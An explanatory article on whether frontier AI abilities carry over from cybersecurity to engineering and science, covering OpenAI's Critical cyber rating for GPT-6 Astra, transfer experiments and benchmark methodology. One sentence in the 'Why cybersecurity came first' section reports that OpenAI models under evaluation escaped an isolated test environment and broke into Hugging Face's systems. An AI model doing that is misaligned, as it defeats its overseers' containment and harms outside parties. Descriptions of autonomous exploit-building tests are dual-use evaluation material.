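# How frontier AI capabilities carry over from cybersecurity to engineering and science, and what that means for restricting access

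## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, search a program for security flaws, draw a machine part, set up an engineering simulation and answer questions about a laboratory protocol. Developers restrict some of these abilities more than others, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has restricted cybersecurity the most. Limits on one field may not work when the underlying ability applies to many.

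OpenAI's flagship model shows the difficulty. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company was placing GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its safety rules and one that none of its models had reached before. At first, only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber functions. The rest of the model was released widely. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would have it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers within days. On 3 November, OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* presented engineering work by the company's models, including a small voice-controlled device that Astra had designed.

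The two announcements do not contradict each other, because the casing of a desk gadget harms nobody, while a working attack on a popular web browser could harm millions of people. But the same model does both jobs, and some of what makes it good at one may well make it good at the other. If so, restricting only cyber requests leaves part of that ability available, while restricting the whole model mostly blocks ordinary work. Even the narrower restriction can affect other work. OpenAI warned in September that its new checks might sometimes slow or stop tasks with no apparent link to cybersecurity.

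### What the Critical level means

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for abilities that could lead to severe harm. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

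For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, gives two conditions. They rely on some security vocabulary. An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw to make a system do something its owner did not intend. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the system's maker does not yet know about, and a hardened system is one with extra layers of defence. A model is Critical if it meets either of these:

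- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits, at every level of severity, across many hardened systems that matter in the real world.
- Given nothing more than a broad goal, it can work out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it through from start to finish.

Either ability is enough, so a model that finds and exploits flaws on its own would count as Critical even if it could not plan a campaign. The Reuters report *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, published in The Straits Times, worded the rule as if a model had to show both abilities.

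OpenAI based its judgement partly on tests in which its security experts gave Astra a goal, such as compromising a widely used browser. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra found unknown flaws and built a working exploit, first against a version of the browser without some of its usual protections and later against the official release. It also broke through an operating system's defences. The outside evidence is a little less clear. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra before release, recorded successful attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases but none on a fully hardened target. The case for "many hardened systems" therefore relies largely on OpenAI's own experiments, with products it has not named. However, OpenAI took the finding seriously enough to delay parts of Astra's development and release.

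The designation applies to only one field. OpenAI rated the same model High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

The browser test also illustrates two terms that come up in nearly every evaluation. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using software tools and reading their results. Astra had a debugger and similar tools, and it worked for 29 hours before its first success. A harness is the software around the model that provides its tools, limits its steps and handles its memory. Here it was Codex, OpenAI's coding product, with web access and up to 64 subagents, which are helper agents that take on parts of the job. A score always depends on both the model and the harness. OpenAI treats its own results as a lower bound because better prompts or a different harness might improve the same model's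 results.

### Why cybersecurity came first

OpenAI was worried about biology before cybersecurity. By its later account, its models were approaching the High threshold for biology in June 2025, when it outlined stronger safeguards. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Seven months later, cybersecurity had reached Critical but biology had not.

Part of the explanation is that a computer can mark a hacking test. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks that OpenAI used, contains 869 challenges, each built around a known flaw in real software. To pass, a model must run its own code on the target machine and retrieve a newly generated secret string. A second AI system checks the route, because the model may have got in through a flaw other than the intended one. Nobody has to wait for a lab culture to grow or a part to arrive, and rerunning the test takes little more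 than computing time.

Biology has no equivalent. OpenAI suspects that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a would-be attacker, but most of its tests assess that skill indirectly, through written questions about failed experiments. OpenAI says further studies in real laboratories might change its conclusion about Astra.

Easy marking also speeds up training, because a developer can reward a model automatically each time it succeeds. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer by Carter Musheno, an intern at the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives this as one reason cyber ability has run ahead of other fields, since training favours skills that are easy to validate, like coding. The other reason is that whole cyber operations take place online. A model can advise on a laboratory procedure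 or explain uranium enrichment, but somebody still has to obtain the biological material or the centrifuges. The primer is more an argument than a measurement, but events in July 2026 fit it. OpenAI models under evaluation got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and no step of the attack required a workshop, a laboratory or a delivery of materials.

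### Dual-use and uplift

An ability is dual-use if it is useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. The standard example is a trial exploit, which a defender writes to find out whether a flaw needs fixing urgently. An attacker can use the same code to break in. Limits on Astra would therefore also prevent some legitimate security work by agencies and businesses, as OpenAI has acknowledged (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

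Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they already had. To measure it, researchers can give one group of novices a model and another only the internet, then set both the same task. The comparison matters because an impressive demonstration may involve very little uplift. Someone who wants to do harm gains nothing from the model if a textbook or a standard program would have served as well.

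Musheno similarly defines a skill as a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. Danger therefore depends on the user as well as the model. A state laboratory with staff and equipment faces different constraints from a novice with a laptop, so the same answer may help one a great deal and the other hardly at all.

### One bracket, three kinds of software

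Frontier models now use three kinds of software for much of their engineering work. An L-shaped steel bracket that holds a camera on the roof of a car can illustrate all three.

Computer-aided design (CAD) produces a software model of the bracket with exact dimensions, such as an arm 100 millimetres long, 30 wide and 3 thick, and a foot with two bolt holes. An engineer can change the thickness and the rest of the model adjusts, and a workshop can use the file to cut the metal. The holes have to line up with the bolts on the roof rail.

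Will the bracket hold? The camera weighs one kilogram, which is a pull of about 10 newtons, and a pothole can multiply that, so suppose a load of 50 newtons at the end of the arm. For a plain flat arm a textbook formula gives the greatest bending stress:

σ = 6FL / (bt²)

Here F is the load, L the length, b the width and t the thickness. The stress is about 111 megapascals. Mild steel starts to bend permanently at around 250, so the bracket is safe. Thinning the arm to 2 millimetres to save weight would raise the stress to 250, leaving no margin.

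The formula ignores the bolt holes and the inside of the bend, where stress concentrates. Finite-element analysis (FEA) accounts for them by dividing the bracket into thousands of small elements, computing how far each element's corners move under the load, and using those movements to calculate the strain and stress in each element.

At motorway speed, the air also pushes on the camera. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) simulates how air or liquid flows around or through an object. It divides the air around the camera into small cells and computes the speed and pressure in each. The results give the total drag and may reveal a pulsing wake that would shake the picture. The engineer can then include the force of the air in the FEA.

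Both simulations return numbers, so an agent can thin the arm, run the analysis again and compare the results, much as it can retry an exploit that failed. Retrieving a secret string from the target machine proves that the exploit worked, but a simulated stress figure doesn't prove that the bracket will hold up on the road. If real potholes load the arm with 150 newtons, the bracket will bend even though a simulation at 50 newtons showed it was safe.

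### Three things that people call transfer

People often say that a model's ability has "transferred" when the model turns out to be good at something new. The word covers three different situations.

Sometimes the model applies a skill it already had to a new target. For example, a model that finds flaws in browsers might go on to find them in the software that controls pumps at a water plant. The damage could be physical, but the skill is still writing exploits, so OpenAI lists disruption of industrial control systems among its cybersecurity scenarios. A skill can also carry over to another field this way. Firmware, the software built into a device, is still code, so a model that has learned to program for the web already has much of the skill it needs to write firmware.

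General ability, by contrast, consists of skills that almost every technical job uses, such as keeping track of a long task, reading a manual, picturing shapes in space and noticing one's own mistakes. A model that improves at these skills improves in many fields at once. Robotics may be an example. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how people had Astra operating robot arms soon after its release, and links this to the spatial reasoning in OpenAI's 3D-modelling demonstrations. The link is plausible, but OpenAI describes Astra's training data only in broad terms, so an outsider cannot rule out that the company trained the model on robot control.

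That would be targeted training, meaning training aimed at the field in which the improvement is then measured. OpenAI now seems to be doing some of this for engineering. In its November post it writes of engineers' work with specialised tools, "We're teaching models to support that work", and Diario TI's *OpenAI usó GPT-6 Astra para diseñar un dispositivo de hardware* reports that the company will use the faults in Astra's design to set requirements for its next models. If those models then draw better parts, the improvement will be poor evidence that cyber ability carries over into engineering, because targeted training would be expected to produce it. It is unclear how much targeted training Astra had received by September.

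Capability transfer in the strict sense is better performance in one field that results from training or general progress not aimed at that field. This includes gains from general ability and from skills reused in another field, but not gains from targeted training. These three sources cannot be identified from a test score, because a correctly designed bracket earns the same mark whether the model learned from thousands of CAD exercises or from none. Most real projects probably mix all three.

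Which controls can restrict an ability depends on where the ability comes from. A filter that recognises exploit-writing can in principle work for a water plant as well as a browser, as long as it responds to what the model is doing and not to the industry the user names. If the ability comes from targeted training, the developer can act much earlier. It knows which field it is training for and when, so it can test the model before and after, leave the training out, or try the result with a few partners first. OpenAI is doing the last of these with its new engineering capabilities. According to Diario TI, a small group of collaborators is testing them, and no release date has been set.

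A developer can't restrict general ability by leaving out a set of training exercises or blocking one kind of request, because the ability that worries the developer also makes the model useful to everybody else. The developer can hold back the whole model or reserve it for vetted users, which the industry calls trusted access, but then the engineer with the camera bracket loses it too. Since nobody aimed for the improvement, the developer may also have no test to detect it before release.

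## Why ability gained in one field appears in others

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a frontier model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of program code, textbooks, equipment manuals and repair forums. A single set of parameters has to predict all of this text, so training favours patterns that the fields share. The same algebra helps the model predict the next line of a physics exercise and of a beam calculation, and a forum thread about a crashed server moves from symptom to suspected cause to test much like one about a seized motor. By the end of pretraining, the model knows something about nearly every subject that people write about, although it can't always use that knowledge.

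Developers then turn to reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for example, the models attempted 512 problems at a time and gave 16 answers to each. The training method makes answers that score above the average for their problem more likely and the rest less likely.

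The method suits mathematics and programming because a computer can mark answers in those subjects as easily as it can mark a hacking test. But each update changes parameters the model also uses for everything else. If the successful answers tended to include a check of an intermediate result, the model will probably check more often in other subjects too.

### One loop for programs, parts and simulations

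The finished model uses these habits in an agent loop, where it writes something, runs it, reads the result and revises. Programmers do the same when they debug. The loop carries over to engineering because much engineering software takes text as input.

An agent can design and test the camera bracket from the previous section by writing code and text files. In CadQuery, a CAD library for Python, the instruction `box(100, 30, 3)` draws the flat arm. CalculiX, a free finite-element solver, reads a text file that lists the mesh, the material and the loads. The keyword `*CLOAD` in that file, followed by the line `tip, 3, -50`, applies a downward force of 50 newtons to the end of the arm. To thicken the arm, the agent changes the last number in the `box` instruction from 3 to 4 and runs everything again, and the stress falls from 111 to about 63 megapascals.

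| Step | Debugging a program | Drawing a part | Simulating a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Source code | CAD script | Input file with mesh, material and loads |
| Run | Test suite | CAD library, which builds the solid | Solver |
| Read | Error message or failed test | Dimensions and rendered views | Stress, deflection, buckling load |
| Revise | Change the faulty line | Change a dimension or move a feature | Change the part, or correct the set-up |

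Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, measured how much feedback from a finite element solver improves agents' designs. They gave coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic 50 design briefs, such as a tubular frame for an off-road vehicle that must survive a rollover. None of 400 first attempts met every requirement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on its second-highest reasoning setting, met about 16% of the requirements at first and 39% after one report from the solver. In a longer run of up to ten attempts, it met 60.5%, and 9 of its 50 designs met every requirement.

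Repetition explains only part of that gain, because the feedback also improved. The longer run added a written design plan, 21 rendered views of each design and, after the sixth attempt, a report of how far the design missed each requirement. Three of the nine passes mostly fixed missing labels and mass data in designs whose physics was already about right. Still, increasing the models' reasoning effort within a single attempt improved the designs much less reliably.

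Agents do much better when a test result shows what went wrong. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to design 46 kinds of mechanism, from clamps to alarm clocks, and tested the designs in a physics simulator. GPT-6 Astra produced 22 working mechanisms when the harness reported which function had failed and by how much, and none when it returned only "pass" or "fail". Some of the pass/fail runs stopped with the work unfinished, so the zero probably exaggerates the difference. But xAI's Grok 4.6 also fell, from 19 to 8. Software debugging is similar, since an error message with a line number is far more useful than a bug report that says "it doesn't work".

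OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) presents a coding model as a tool for "the full spectrum of professional work on a computer". The same loop can serve many fields, but that doesn't prove that practice in one improves performance in another. To show that, researchers have to train a model in one field and test it in another.

### Training in one field, testing in others

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters). They trained one copy by RL on mathematics problems alone, rewarding only correct final answers. They trained other copies on the same problems by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, here generated by a larger Qwen model.

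The RL copy improved in fields it had not practised. Its score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and from 42.6% to 57.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two imitating copies also got better at mathematics and science but got worse at programming.

To express such results as one number, the team defined a Transferability Index. For each group of tests, they first averaged the relative gains:

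G = average of (score after training − score before) / score before

They then divided the gain in other fields by the gain in mathematics:

TI = 100 × G(other fields) / G(mathematics)

A score of 100 means the other fields improved as much as mathematics in relative terms, and a score below zero means they got worse. The copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 79.6 for other kinds of reasoning and 29.3 for tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a conversation.

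I would not lean on the 79.6.

The index depends heavily on ACPBench, a planning test on which the untrained model scored only 10.7% and the RL copy 65.4%. That jump accounts for about 87% of the relative gain outside mathematics. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested the same untrained model in 2026, it scored 54.3% on ACPBench. With that score as the baseline and everything else unchanged, the index drops to about 14. Because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, a small gain there can also inflate it. One imitating copy scored 741.5, even though it had got worse at programming and medical questions.

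The individual scores are more informative. Cheng, Huang and colleagues used RL to train the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B on mathematics problems from the earlier study.

| Test | Qwen before → after (%) | Gemma before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
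| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

Both models got better at mathematics, but in other areas one often improved while the other got worse. Qwen lost some of its ability to use tools, the skill an agent needs most.

Their explanation is that RL mostly changes which strategies a model prefers. In an idealised version of the training, the chance that the model picks a working strategy for a new problem becomes:

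P(working) = P₀(favoured and working) / P₀(favoured)

P₀ stands for the model's probabilities before training, and "favoured" means the strategies that the training problems reward most. Suppose that before training, a model tries systematic search on 20% of attempts at a scheduling problem, algebra on 30% and guesswork on 50%, and that only search works. If training favours search and algebra, the chance of picking search rises from 20% to 40%. If training favours algebra alone, that chance falls to zero, and the model in effect loses its ability to solve scheduling problems.

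The team also compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which fits the theory. About 13% of the later answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the model's 16 earlier answers to the same question. Those strategies may have been new, or too rare to appear in 16 tries.

If RL mainly draws out what a model already has, the content of pretraining should matter, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,000 examples from each of six fields and tested every model in all six. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training examples came from another field. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables and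 "simulation" (predicting a program's output) improved mainly when the examples came from the same field. The team suspects that pretraining had covered the first three fields much more thoroughly. Training in other fields also helped less on hard tests than on easy ones.

Other results are mixed. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often lowered programming scores, while training on programming helped an instruction-tuned model on most other tests. *ReST-RL* (2025) used programming data alone to train a value model, which estimates how promising an unfinished answer is. When this value model guided another model, the guided model's mathematics score rose from 78.0% to 82.8%, but its science score rose only from 44.9% to 46.0%.

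Agent tasks are more like engineering work. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes an agent trained on 363 office tasks, such as editing spreadsheets, searching for files and arranging meetings. None involved software engineering, but successful attempts typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. The agent's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering test, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, according to *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a later paper from the same group. The skill most likely to have carried over is keeping track of a long job.

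Training can also teach an agent to rely on help it won't have elsewhere. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), most transfer between environments was positive, but training in BabyAI, a simple simulated world, lowered agents' scores on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the agents had learned to depend on the list. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) recommends training environments that contain more information and require more planning, because these better prepare an agent for unfamiliar fields.

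None of these experiments trained a model on hacking and then tested it on machine design. Most also used models far smaller than Astra. They make transfer between technical fields plausible, but a developer can't use them to predict how much transfer will occur in the next frontier model.

### Where the cyber skill came from

Anthropic and OpenAI describe different routes to strong hacking ability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organisations. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its hacking skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. If so, this is capability transfer in the strict sense, though between closely related skills, since working out why a program crashes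 is part of working out how to exploit the crash.

OpenAI, by contrast, trained GPT-5.3-Codex directly to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work*. It was the first model OpenAI trained this way and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity, so some of its cyber ability probably came from targeted training. The evidence available to outsiders for either company's account comes almost entirely from the company itself.

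In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the latest cyber abilities came from steady progress rather than a sudden jump. Meserole is executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the large AI developers support. He pointed to a forecast from early 2025 that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering test, would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%. He also listed real discoveries: one flaw in a widely used database in 2024, then 15 unknown flaws found by a university team in 2025 and roughly 20 by Google.

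Anthropic's safety document for Mythos Preview describes "a striking leap" in many scores over the company's previous frontier model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Both descriptions can be true, because when a field improves fast enough, every new model is a large step up from the last.

The trend provides little evidence about its cause, though. Meserole's forecast is about ordinary software engineering, so it is consistent with hacking skill growing along with coding skill. But scores would also keep rising if developers trained each new model on more security exercises. His list of discoveries can't show which explanation is right either, because different teams searched different software with different tools.

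### What carries over poorly

Spatial placement is one weak point. A CAD script gives the position of each part as numbers, and a wrong number may not produce an error. A misspelt variable usually stops a program, but a CAD library can export two parts that occupy the same space, so an agent has to check for collisions. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested did this mainly by calculation and made little use of rendered images. Astra still solved 20 of the 46 tasks when its designing agent could not see images. All four models in the main test did worst where parts had to touch, slide, lock or release.

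Workshop knowledge is harder to acquire from text because people have written little of it down. An experienced machinist may know how a particular lathe drifts as it warms up, or how tight a joint should feel. Zhang and colleagues list friction, manufacturing tolerances, misalignment and variations in material as reasons a mechanism that works in simulation may jam when built. They printed and assembled several of the designs only as demonstrations, so the prototypes don't show how often designs that work in simulation also work when built.

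Training also works less well where no quick, reliable check exists. Cheng, Hao and colleagues could mark mathematics by comparing answers and programming by running the code, but they needed another AI model to mark science answers. Because its marking was less reliable, they filtered the science questions more strictly, keeping only 3,600 of 232,000, compared with about 54,000 of 162,000 mathematics problems.

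Even a fast check can miss an important fault. Astra had simulation tools but no set tests for an alarm clock design. It ran the timekeeping mechanism for ten simulated minutes and tested the striker separately, but never tested the whole sequence of setting, ringing and stopping the alarm. In the finished design, the hour wheel ran into the alarm lever.

Physical tests would catch more of these faults, but they are far too slow for this kind of training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues used 8,192 marked answers for each round of 512 problems in their mathematics training. A laboratory that built and broke one test part a day would need more than 22 years to produce enough results for one round.

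## How transfer is measured

Unlike the researchers who trained small models in the previous section, outsiders who study a frontier model don't know exactly what it was trained on, so they have to infer transfer from its performance. They can compare the scores of many models across fields, estimate how long a task each model can handle, write tasks that no model can have memorised, or measure how much a model helps people.

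### Scores of many models

The comparison starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If models that do well in one column tend to do well in the rest, a single number per model, usually called general ability, can summarise much of the table. The simplest version is a one-factor model:

score = a + b × general ability + remainder

Every benchmark has its own a and b. The constant a is the expected score of a model whose general ability is zero on the chosen scale. The slope b is how many points the score rises per unit of general ability. The remainder is the part of the score that general ability doesn't predict, which may come from a skill specific to the field, targeted training, a better harness or luck.

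The numbers in this example are all invented. Researchers use a dozen older models to estimate that a model's CAD score is 10 + 12 × its general ability and its hacking score is 5 + 15 × its general ability. They then test Model A, whose general ability is 3, and its successor Model B, whose general ability is 4.

| Test (invented scores) | Model | Predicted | Actual | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
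| CAD | A | 46 | 45 | −1 |
| CAD | B | 58 | 73 | +15 |
| Hacking | A | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| Hacking | B | 65 | 66 | +1 |

Model B beats Model A by 28 points in CAD. General ability accounts for 12 of those points. The other 16 are the difference between the two models' remainders, where a remainder is a model's score minus the score its general ability predicts. If older models usually scored within 4 points of what was predicted for them, Model B's remainder of 15 is unlikely to be luck. In hacking, Model B scored about what its general ability predicts.

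The 15 points are a jump in one field alone, so they more likely came from training aimed at that field, such as a batch of CAD exercises, than from transfer. Transfer from general progress would appear in the 12 points that came with the rise in general ability. Even those are ambiguous, because scores would also rise together if the developer had trained separately for CAD, hacking and chemistry.

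*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examines this ambiguity. It describes two worlds in which benchmark scores look roughly the same. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, while in a "contingent" world the abilities are separate and developers work on each because customers want them all.

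Epoch looked for the general factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. One component captured about half of that variation. CadEval, a CAD test, had a weight of 0.24 in that component, almost the same as the 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, the software-engineering test. Models scored high on a smaller component if they were strong at agent tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch treats this as weak evidence for the contingent view.

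The general factor may also be less informative than its name suggests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor largely stood in for model size. A larger model may well do better in every field, which counts as transfer from general progress but doesn't show whether training on exploits improves mechanical design. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that the factors also depend strongly on which models and benchmarks researchers include.

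### What the correlations show

A correlation measures the strength of a relationship on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. Epoch AI compared its benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. This small difference initially suggests that the field matters little.

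However, much of that agreement may arise because models improve over time, as Epoch itself warns. A 2019 model scores lower than a 2025 model on almost any test, so a table that covers both will show high correlations whatever the tests measure. Comparing models released within a few months of each other is more informative, but it includes fewer models and smaller differences.

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' general ability with their scores on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. The correlations were 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. (The paper prints them as negative because it scores models higher for knowing less.) WMDP scores correlated about as strongly with the computing power used in training, which fits Kearns's finding about size.

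These relationships are strong, but they concern knowledge. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) found that knowing about cybersecurity does not imply being able to attack or defend a system. In *FUSE* (2026), a test of 12 models, the rank correlation between hazardous knowledge and the severity of the models' harmful answers was 0.47, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.85, so the true relationship could be strong or absent.

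Correlations between benchmark scores can be misleading when few models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for agents, one correlation with a general-knowledge test fell from 0.85 to 0.16 when the number of models rose from nine to twenty. Another, between two safety measures, was −0.64 with seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but practically zero with eighteen.

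Scores on two tests can also correlate because the tests partly measure the same skills. An exploit is a program, so a hacking test also measures ordinary programming ability. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a system for scoring cyber scenarios that leaves out general software engineering for this reason. A higher score on such a narrow measure after training in ordinary coding would be better evidence of transfer than a higher score on a test full of routine programming.

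### How Epoch combines benchmarks

The straight line in the one-factor model fails near the top of a test. In the invented example, a model with a general ability of 8 would score 106% in CAD. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, uses an S-shaped curve instead:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to b. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the whole table, so it can compare two models that haven't taken the same tests, as long as other models' results link those tests. Epoch sets the arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

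A benchmark's slope, or how sharply its scores rise with general capability, matters when comparing fields. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks of equal difficulty. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same gain in general ability produces both increases, so the larger increase on ARC-AGI is not evidence of a special gain in the skill it tests.

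Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* measures capability in one field by keeping the difficulties and slopes fixed and recalculating each model's score from that field's benchmarks alone. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical 160-point model, but worse elsewhere. The five-point gap is the ECI's version of the remainder. But the method scales every field to grow at the same overall pace, so the scores can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than software engineering.

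The cyber version adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks, because the general index contains almost none. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used an early version of this measure and put Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. That is a real jump in exploit development, but it doesn't show that the gain was specific to cybersecurity, because the model could have been equally far ahead of the trend in everything else.

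The ECI uses the mathematics of item response theory, a method for comparing students who took different exams. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon et al., 2026) points out that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data that the standard methods were designed for. Any flaws in the benchmark scores also carry over into the ECI.

### Task length by field

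A score of 60% in CAD and 60% in chemistry may represent very different levels of skill. Time offers a common unit. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers record how long skilled people take over each task and whether the model succeeds. From these they estimate the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model has an even chance of success. The curve is:

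P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's average β on its own tasks is about 0.6. At that value, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. These times are how long a person would take, and agents usually finish much sooner.

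METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this idea to published scores on nine benchmarks. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system, which METR measured differently, doubled in about 20 months.

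The gap for computer use may matter to engineers. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the benchmarks, attributed 75% of failed attempts to inaccurate mouse clicks. An agent needs to click accurately to operate a CAD program through its menus, but not to write CAD scripts. A time horizon for "mechanical design" would therefore depend heavily on whether the test required using menus or writing scripts.

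For some tasks, length predicts difficulty poorly. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline gives a "horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes, which doesn't measure the model's skill well, since a question about a long film may concern one scene. METR left such cases out of its main comparison. Even where the method works, many of the human times were estimates, and for some benchmarks METR had only an overall score and had to assume β.

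Later work has added more caveats than new fields. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the original researchers stressed that the margins of error are wide. The estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. He also estimated that an earlier Claude model had a horizon of about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR's tracker for newer models, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covers mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

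The UK's AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete alone had been doubling within months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. METR's 2025 comparison contained no mechanical-design or laboratory benchmark, although it listed ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, among possible additions. Similar growth rates in hacking and mathematics are consistent with transfer, but also with the simpler explanation that developers trained their models on both because both are easy to mark.

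### Tasks that no model has seen

A model that has seen a benchmark's answers in training may repeat them. To rule this out, evaluators write new tasks or keep old ones private, and compare the results with scores on public tests in the same field.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier. On CAISI's set, which included unpublished tests, it performed like GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its set in advance, so it could not pick tests on which the model did badly.

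One of the unpublished tests was PortBench, in which a model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, public (%) | PortBench, unpublished (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 |

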